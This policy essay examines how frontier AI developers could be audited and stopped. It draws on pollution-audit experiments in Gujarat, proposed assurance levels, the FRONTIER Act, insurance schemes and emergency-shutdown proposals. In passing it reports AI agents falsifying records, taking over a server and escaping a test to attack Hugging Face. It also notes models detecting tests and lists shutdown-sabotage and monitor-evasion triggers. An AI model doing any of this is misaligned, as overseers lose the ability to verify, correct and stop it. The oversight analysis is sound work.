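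Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably skipped them. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the new auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

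Auditors' reports under the old system turned out to be largely false. For soot and other suspended particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while independent checks put the figure at 59 per cent. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73 per cent of plants, but the checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly where they had the new incentives, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate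 falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped.

With better audits, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, because they were the most likely to be punished when auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the plant was less than 50 per cent over.

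Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and bonuses together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also warn that over a longer period the checkers might collude with the auditors.

### What more inspections changed

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an inspection experiment that the same economists ran alongside the audit one. Of 960 plants, 481 got extra inspections and 479 served as a comparison. Each plant in the first group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of inspection in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. The researchers chose the plants for extra inspections at random and left the penalties to the regulator.

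*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly when inspections roughly doubled. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that the plants already had working equipment but mostly left it unused. On the extra visits, inspectors found many more plants at one or two times the legal limit but no additional plants at five or ten times. The regulator already knew about the plants with these extreme violations, which were the ones it punished.

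Extra inspections mostly found violations that the regulator was unlikely to punish, so most plants had little reason to change. According to Microeconomic Insights, an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day. The regulator did penalize some plants, sometimes by closing them, so the result doesn't prove that detection without penalties achieves nothing.

The experiment also supports one of the arguments for official discretion. Using a model fitted to the results, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when they were chosen at random. Under its targeting, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and could visit the dirtiest ten times. Reserving harsh penalties for a few extreme cases was less valuable than discretion over which plants to inspect,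 and the researchers recommend milder, more certain penalties.

Other evidence supports this. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine for water pollution in the United States cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, because other plants responded almost as strongly as the one fined. *Benefits and Costs of Emissions Trading* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in Gujarat that placed some plants in a market for pollution permits, so that every unit of pollution had a price. Those plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than plants under the old rules.

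The inspection experiment is a warning about AI reforms that only add tests and reports. California may learn of many more problems from SB 53's incident reports than it does now. But if developers see that the state acts only after a disaster, reports of smaller problems will probably have little effect on what they do.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Self-certification works best when a second person can repeat the measurement. The engineers in Gujarat could return to a chimney and compare their reading with the auditor's. Frontier developers' capability thresholds mostly can't be checked this way. METR's estimates for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating. Some facts about a developer's safeguards are much easier to check, such as whether staff stopped a run within 30 minutes of an alert, or whether a classifier blocks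 a known attack. A developer could reasonably certify those itself if an outsider repeated a random sample of the checks.

Self-certification also requires that harms be small and slow enough to correct. Toy recalls and even the grounding of the 737 MAX depended on people noticing an accident and preventing the next one. Many AI failures, such as bad advice and faulty code, can be handled this way, and self-certification with recalls may suit them well. A company can switch off a model on its own servers faster than an airline can ground its planes, but it can't switch off weights it has published. Waiting for a first accident is also unacceptable when that accident could be an outbreak of an engineered pathogen.

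In frontier AI, the certifier has only partial backing from a credible authority. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but this power doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally. The American government has shown that it can act within hours, but under criteria that developers can't read. Both fall far short of the FDA, whose approval a company needs before it can sell a product.

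The most serious flaw in the comparison is that an AI model can detect a test and change its behaviour. A plant's manager may run the filters only on the day of an audit, but the chimney itself can't detect the audit. Astra often identified its situation as a possible test. Repeating a test with a second, honest examiner would catch a developer that had misreported the result, but it wouldn't catch a model that behaved well both times because it detected the test.

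In other respects, a regulator of frontier AI would have an easier job than Gujarat's pollution board, which oversees about 20,000 plants and judges a year's emissions from a few brief visits. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their computers can record what AI agents do in real time. A regulator with access to those records could monitor every frontier developer far more closely than the board has ever been able to monitor a plant.

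## What does an outside examiner need?

A pollution inspector in Gujarat can take a reading at the chimney, but an outside examiner of a frontier developer depends on the company for almost everything: the model, the logs of what it has done, and the staff who can explain them. Unless a contract or a law provides otherwise, the company decides how much the examiner learns.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses the term "supplementation" for work in which outsiders lend a developer expertise or extra staff during a busy period of testing. This probably improves the developer's own assessment, but it isn't an independent check of that assessment.

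### Access to models, records and people

An outside examiner needs evidence beyond the developer's tests, because repeating them won't catch a model that recognises them as tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to switch off a model's safeguards to see the worst it can do, read the logs of its training and testing, and study its internal calculations for signs that it is holding back. Researchers can't yet read a model's intentions reliably this way, but a model can fake its answers more easily than its internal workings.

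The logs have to be trustworthy too. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records. If a company or its agents can edit the logs, even a careful auditor may accept a false account of what happened.

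Examiners need to talk to staff because some failures have little to do with the model. No test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown that OpenAI's on-call staff would let a suspicious run continue, but an examiner could have learned this from interviews and incident records.

An audit can also be accurate about everything it covered and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier research model, or approve a system whose filters the company changes a week later. Safe components may become dangerous when combined, for example when software assembles a model's harmless-looking answers into an attack. A company may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly. The US review of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness, since it covered the customer version but the attack on Hugging Face came from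 internal tests.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its chips. In *compute accounting*, an auditor compares the computing power a company has with what it claims to have done with that power. A large gap might mean poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what it sees and for how long. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

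| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system from outside, with safety filters on or off; the company's statements about itself | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
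| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to models' internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas it didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
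| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the lower two levels, auditors can catch mistakes, sloppiness and some cherry-picking of results, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they start to look for deception. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it may be needed to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

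They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by about mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

The levels are useful mainly because they make it harder to oversell an audit. A company that has passed a three-week outside test can truthfully advertise that independent experts examined its model. A customer who knew the audit was only AAL-1 would also know that the experts had accepted much of what the company told them without checking it.

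### A standard to examine against

The most readily available standard is the developer's own safety framework. An auditor can check whether the company did what it promised, but a company with a weak framework will pass easily.

A federal bill would go further for the biggest companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republican congressmen, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed it on 23 July. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is among the original co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) would create two kinds of examiner. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own framework. A "very large" developer is one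 with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. It would also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

The bill defines "good enough" as reducing catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and carry a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that bet, especially those who would bear the damage without sharing in the benefits. The calculation also requires a probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate to within a factor of ten.

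Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the reasoning behind this approach, which is that private verifiers can keep their standards current more easily than legislators can, and compete to improve them. It then criticises how the approach works in practice.

But they can only choose among methods that exist. In an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's proposed federal law, Khan notes that the proposed audits also rely on methods that "do not yet exist". An IVO would have the same problem as the developers. It could still say that the evidence doesn't support a company's conclusion, which a company under pressure to launch is less likely to admit.

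### Competence and security

Few people can do this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in outside safety evaluation of frontier AI had a few hundred full-time employees in total. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. No single group is expert in biology, hacking, model internals and corporate governance, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Law firms and accountants could supply some of the other skills.

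Money is a smaller obstacle. Three years of examination at $5 million a year would cost $15 million, or 0.15 per cent of the $10 billion a developer must have spent on AI in three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

Many of the best-qualified examiners used to work for the developers and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company being examined, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical question. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are so scarce, but a team could end up relying on a former employee for its most important technical judgement.

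Deep access also puts a model's weights at risk of theft. Developers already face similar risks when they let in financial auditors or possible buyers. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and different people can see different parts of the business. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only with small models that were not in commercial use.

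Security rules should protect the examiner's work too. If a developer can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict its yearly auditor's note-taking and copying. That is understandable, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. For IVOs, the bill would allow only "narrowly tailored" restrictions, and an IVO would have to describe in its report anything important that it couldn't see.

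### Who hires the examiner?

The Institute for Law & AI's main objection to IVOs is that developers would typically select and pay them. A developer can ask several IVOs about their methods and choose the one that seems least likely to delay a launch. The IVO knows it may lose next year's contract if it is too strict. Even without lying, it can give the client the benefit of the doubt in close cases, which are common in frontier AI.

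The FRONTIER Act addresses the crudest version of this problem. A large developer may not make payment for its yearly audit depend on the results, and the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. For IVOs, the Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable finding, even if its current fee doesn't.

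Accountants limit this danger by avoiding clients that provide more than about 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. That is difficult in a market this small, because a firm that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20 per cent from each.

An examiner that takes no fee can also depend on developers. During its work at OpenAI, METR worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. Testers need access to the next model as much as consultants need the next contract, so changing who pays won't be enough if developers can still refuse access.

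The bill does give IVOs one strong reason to be careful. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. This could work well if failures were frequent and visible, but a lenient IVO could collect fees for years before a rare disaster exposed it. It would also have little to fear from lawsuits, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. There is a case for some immunity, since few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but this version also protects careless examiners.

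### Assignment, pooled fees and insurance

Officials could assign examiners to developers, ideally at random, as in the Gujarat audit experiment. An official who chose an examiner directly could send a hostile one to a company the government disliked, a realistic concern after Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration. Drawing at random from a public list of qualified examiners would make this harder. Random assignment achieves less when only two or three groups can do the job.

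Developers could instead pay into a common fund, run by a regulator or an industry body, that pays the examiners. Then no examiner would depend on one company for its income. Someone would still have to set the fee, and too low a fee leads to poor work. If the industry ran the fund, developers could jointly underfund it. Pooling also achieves little if each developer still chooses its examiner, because the examiner still has a reason to please that developer, so it works best when examiners are assigned.

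The Institute for Law & AI prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge risky companies more. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers' incentives make them natural employers of auditors. If a developer needed insurance to operate, an insurer could stop it by refusing to sell it any.

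This argument is strong for moderate, fairly common losses, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. It is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer pays no more than the policy limit. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The public's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's is only $1 million, so the premium would reflect about a hundredth of the risk. Developers could raise the limit by pooling their liabilities, as American nuclear plants do, but there would still be a limit.

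Insurers also price risks from past claims, and nobody has a claims history for engineered pandemics. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether. Even a willing insurer cares only about harm that a court would hold the developer liable for, and it would have to hire its inspectors from the same few hundred people. Insurance would be a good addition to public oversight, especially for cyber incidents, but a poor substitute for it where the worst harms are the main concern.

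Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence about which would work for frontier AI, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Their AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs much of the access that AAL-3 calls for, but it would let developers choose their own IVOs.

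### Freedom to report, and time to keep looking

An examiner's finding is of little use to the public if the developer can delay or rewrite it. Developers should still have a chance to correct factual errors and remove real secrets, since an IVO's full report could contain instructions for defeating a safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days, and the department could review redactions that seemed too broad.

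Findings also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and started rolling out Astra 56 days later. The bill would require an IVO to report at least every six months, so both launches could have fallen between two reports. To reduce this gap, an IVO would have to send a new report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the department could order an extra assessment at any time.

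Brundage and colleagues would examine the parts of a company that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. An auditor might look at a company's management once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of public systems automatically. A certificate would lapse when the company changed something important. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should make it lapse.

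An examiner who stays inside the company has a better chance of keeping up. Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates this with an invented developer called Unicorn, which notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. The resident examiners already know about the model because they have watched its development for months. A separate federal team then tests the model. Its specialists examine the same danger at every developer, so they can compare companies.

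This division of labour is sensible. Residents learn how a company works, but after a year there they may also start to see things its way. Visitors are less likely to, and they can notice when one company rates a risk "low" that another would rate "high". The arrangement also covers internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents began. Its main weakness is that the government would need to recruit two sets of experts from a very small pool.

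### The schemes compared

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, requires the least of its signatories, who can choose any auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately let in embedded evaluators, including METR and Apollo. These evaluators have better access, but its terms depend on an agreement with the developer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry, and the leading companies later produced a plan for one. Its independence would depend on whether membership is compulsory and who controls its rules. If it copied FINRA, the brokers' regulator, a developer couldn't escape oversight by resigning, and a government agency could overrule the body.

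States have proposed or tried several forms of outside examination. Under California's SB 813, as the Institute for Law & AI describes it, a developer that met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general would gain protection from lawsuits. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that SB 813's sponsor agreed in June to amend it to work together with AB 1405, another bill on outside assessment. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. The institute wrote that SB 813 had failed, but according to later reports the governor signed it. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it.

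| Scheme | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who sees the findings | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | None in law | The developer and its board committee | Nothing automatic; possibly a deception case if the company broke its promise |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement | It varies; METR took no fee for its August investigation | What the agreement allows | The developer; the public sees what the agreement allows | The developer decides |
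| Standards body, if built like FINRA | The body | Members, through fees | What the body's rules require | The body and the agency above it | Fines or expulsion, subject to the agency's review |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly auditor | The developer | The developer | All reasonably necessary records, staff and systems | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | Publication of the finding; a possible fine or injunction for breaking the framework |
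| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | The same, without redactions | The developer and the Commerce Department together; the public gets a redacted copy | A written response; referral for an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| SB 813, as the institute describes it | The developer, from accredited bodies | The developer | – | – | No protection from lawsuits |
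| Resident examiners | The government | – | Continuing presence during development | The government | – |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | What the insurer demands | The insurer | Higher premiums or no cover |

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably override the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315, because it bars states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. Trahan is now reworking the bill, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would displace only less strict state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

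Preserving stricter state laws would make a failure of federal oversight less damaging, but it would also require more audits from the same few experts. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, has warned about "regulatory moats", rules that protect big companies because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The bill's high thresholds reduce that risk, but they would also leave out a small company with a dangerous model.

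### When the examiner finds a problem

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and an IVO concludes that a very large developer can't contain its agents. The IVO sends its report, with a list of corrections, to the company and the Commerce Department on the same day. The company has 14 days to describe the action it has taken or "intends to take". The IVO then has seven days to say whether that would be enough, and the department has the exchange by day 30.

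If the IVO finds the plan inadequate, the bill does not expressly require anything more. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access or missing a deadline for a response. A developer that meets these requirements can avoid the fines even if it changes very little. The bill requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Those rules could close the gap, but a department that wanted to avoid a confrontation could write weak ones.

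The bill is stricter when a catastrophe is imminent, requiring the IVO to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then consider an emergency order. But OpenAI's staff did not think they were facing a catastrophe when they let the run continue on 27 June. An outside examiner who found the same evidence might well have called it a serious deficiency instead. The company would then have had two weeks to reply, and the attack on Hugging Face began exactly two weeks after 27 June.

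OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar arrangements. Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab and used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Now that the developers say they want outside evaluators, she wants to know what happens when those evaluators find a problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

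## What would a binding power to stop require?

A law that lets someone halt a dangerous AI model has to settle eight things: what triggers an order, who can issue it, how strong the evidence must be, which activities it covers, whether it applies during an appeal, what limits it, how it ends, and what the penalty is for disobeying it. Several American proposals from 2026 settle some of these well, but each leaves gaps.

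### The parts of a stopping power

The *trigger* is the event or finding that allows the authority to act. If it is vague, officials can use it against companies they dislike, and developers can't tell what to avoid. If it is very specific, it won't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Legislators also have to decide whether a finding of danger is enough or whether harm must come first. Harm is much easier to prove than danger, but some harms are so large that the authority should act before they happen.

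An order to stop a model needs a named decision-maker, because if three agencies can act, each may wait for the others. A judge is more independent than a cabinet secretary but slower, and usually knows less about AI.

The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker has to be. Suppose officials see a 30 per cent chance that a model has copied itself out of its developer's control. If the law required them to show that this was more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil cases, they would have to wait. Most people would rather pause the model for a few days while someone investigated. A sensible law would allow short or mild orders on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence for longer or harsher ones. Similarly, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days.

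*Scope* matters because a model can do harm during training, inside the company or after release. An order that only bans sales would not stop a model in the developer's own data centre from breaking into other computers.

If an appeal suspends an order to stop a model, the developer can appeal and keep the model running until the case ends. If the order stays in force during the appeal, the developer of a safe model loses sales while it waits for a judge. The second rule is better in an emergency, provided the court has to decide within days.

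*Limits* restrict an order to what the danger requires. If a model's agents misuse their internet access, officials can cut off that access and leave the rest running. The law also has to provide a way to lift the order. Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the Fable 5 shutdown without any published conditions to meet. One simple remedy is for an order to expire unless officials justify renewing it.

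The last part is a penalty for defiance that costs the developer more than obeying would.

### California's recommendations

California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom released in November 2026, covers most of these parts, but its recommendations have no legal force. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One of the experts, Gillian Hadfield, had co-written the article arguing that AI labs shouldn't grade their own homework.

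Under California's proposal, the state could order an emergency shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer would have the first responsibility to contain the problem, and the state would step in only if the company can't or won't, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reports.

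That condition is reasonable, since the developer knows its systems best, but the events of July 2026 show how it could fail. California's report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the state had counted the server takeover that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July as a critical incident, the company would have had to report it by 7 July under the shorter deadline, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An official could well have seen a serious risk of loss of control, but OpenAI had already taken the server offline and rebuilt it, so it could have replied that it was dealing with the problem. The condition would work better if it depended on whether the company's response was adequate, though the state would then need people able to judge that.

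The governor's summary gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an office. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. If that office also gave the orders, it would be investigating its own decisions.

Al Bayan reports that developers would have to prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access to their systems. The state could also cap the use of AI to design better AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to it. Unlike an emergency order, such a cap could apply for years to research that hasn't yet gone wrong.

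An order would take effect immediately and stay in force during court review, unless the developer persuaded a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. UA.News describes these protections, which are better than anything Anthropic had in June. The governor's recommendations don't include a penalty for defying an order, so legislators would have to add one.

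Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms and mentioned independent evaluation.

Part of this idea appeared earlier in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Two years later, he issued an order asking experts to consider a shutoff, as CBS News reports in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

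### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal version, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a model. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year.

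The bill has the most detailed triggers of any of these proposals. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists as triggers a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage also counts. These thresholds are far lower than SB 53's 50 deaths or $1 billion, and several triggers require no damage.

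Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The triggers for using it are narrower, because they require an incident to have already happened, and most concern a model acting against its developer's wishes. A model that helped design a virus by following a terrorist's instructions might not meet any of the triggers before people died, and perhaps not afterward either.

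The secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have the company disable one ability or reduce the model's computing power. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could later go to a federal appeals court in Washington.

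The bill's largest gap is its scope. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face, which inspired the bill, began inside a test, and OpenAI never meant to release the model most involved, so the bill probably wouldn't have applied.

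It makes sense to exempt tests from reporting, because testers provoke misbehaviour on purpose and a developer that had to report every instance would have a reason to test less. But the exemption should end when a model escapes the test and gets into somebody else's computers.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so the fine would use up less than a fifth of it. A law that relies on fines alone lets the richest developers pay and carry on. If officials can also get a court to back the order, executives who ignore it risk jail for contempt.

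On 26 November the bill was still in a House committee. Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### A licence or an emergency order

California's shutdown power and the Kill Switch Act both rely on *emergency orders*, which stop an activity already under way. Under a *licence*, a developer needs permission before it starts. A developer seeking a licence must show that its model is safe enough, while an official giving an emergency order must show that the model is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is near a capability threshold, the side with the burden of proof loses.

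Licensing and emergency orders also differ when the authority does nothing. Under licensing, the model stays off the market, so an understaffed agency holds up safe products. If the agency must instead issue an emergency order to stop a model, its inaction leaves the model running and the public unprotected. The American drug law of 1938 was a compromise, since it treated the agency's silence as approval.

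In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to a licence for frontier models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to cars, aircraft and drugs, and called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate the models. Every frontier model would go through technical testing and auditing. If it fell short of high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" (quoted in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Accredited private bodies could do the testing instead of government agencies, according to Goel's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*.

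Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk.

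Aircraft makers need a certificate before they can sell a new design, so Amodei's comparison suggests that developers would need the agency's approval before releasing a model. But a power to block unacceptable models suggests that they could release a model unless the agency objected. Legislators who wanted to adopt the plan would have to choose between these rules, and the choice matters more than most of the technical details.

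Even the weaker reading goes well beyond what OpenAI proposed eight days earlier, a plan in which the evaluator could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. This reading also goes beyond the bill that Anthropic itself drafted in November, under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before anything stopped.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes introducing a licence in stages. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models to a standards body for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. TechCentral reports that Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all responded favourably within a day or so. Amodei's plan has been less well received. When he repeated his call to Congress around 1 December, Terry (2026), in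 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

| Part | California's emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act | Amodei's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, if the company doesn't act | A listed incident outside testing | Failure to meet safety standards |
| Decision-maker | "The state" | Secretary of homeland security | A federal agency |
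| Standard of proof | Compelling evidence | The secretary's determination | "High standards of safety", still to be defined |
| Scope | Training, agents and access | Systems offered to outsiders | Release, before or after the fact |
| During an appeal | The order stands unless a judge suspends it | The order stands during reconsideration | – |
| Limits | Least restrictive measure | Proportionate measure | Largest developers only |
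| Lifting the order | When the imminent danger has passed | – | – |
| Penalty for defiance | – | Up to $20 million a day | – |

(A dash means that the summaries and press reports cited here give no rule.)

A licence is the better tool for dangers that existing tests can detect and for releases that nobody can undo, while an emergency order is better for dangers that testing before release missed. A licence for release also comes too late to prevent accidents during training. SB 1047 would have imposed conditions before training began, and a new law could do the same.

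### When the test is wrong

Any of these powers will sometimes stop a safe model. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how often. Suppose developers produce 20 frontier models a year, of which one is dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. In an average year:

| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
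| 1 dangerous model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 19 safe models | 1.9 | 17.1 |

The authority would make 2.8 stops a year, of which 1.9, or about two-thirds, would be of safe models. This happens even though the test is right nine times out of ten, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

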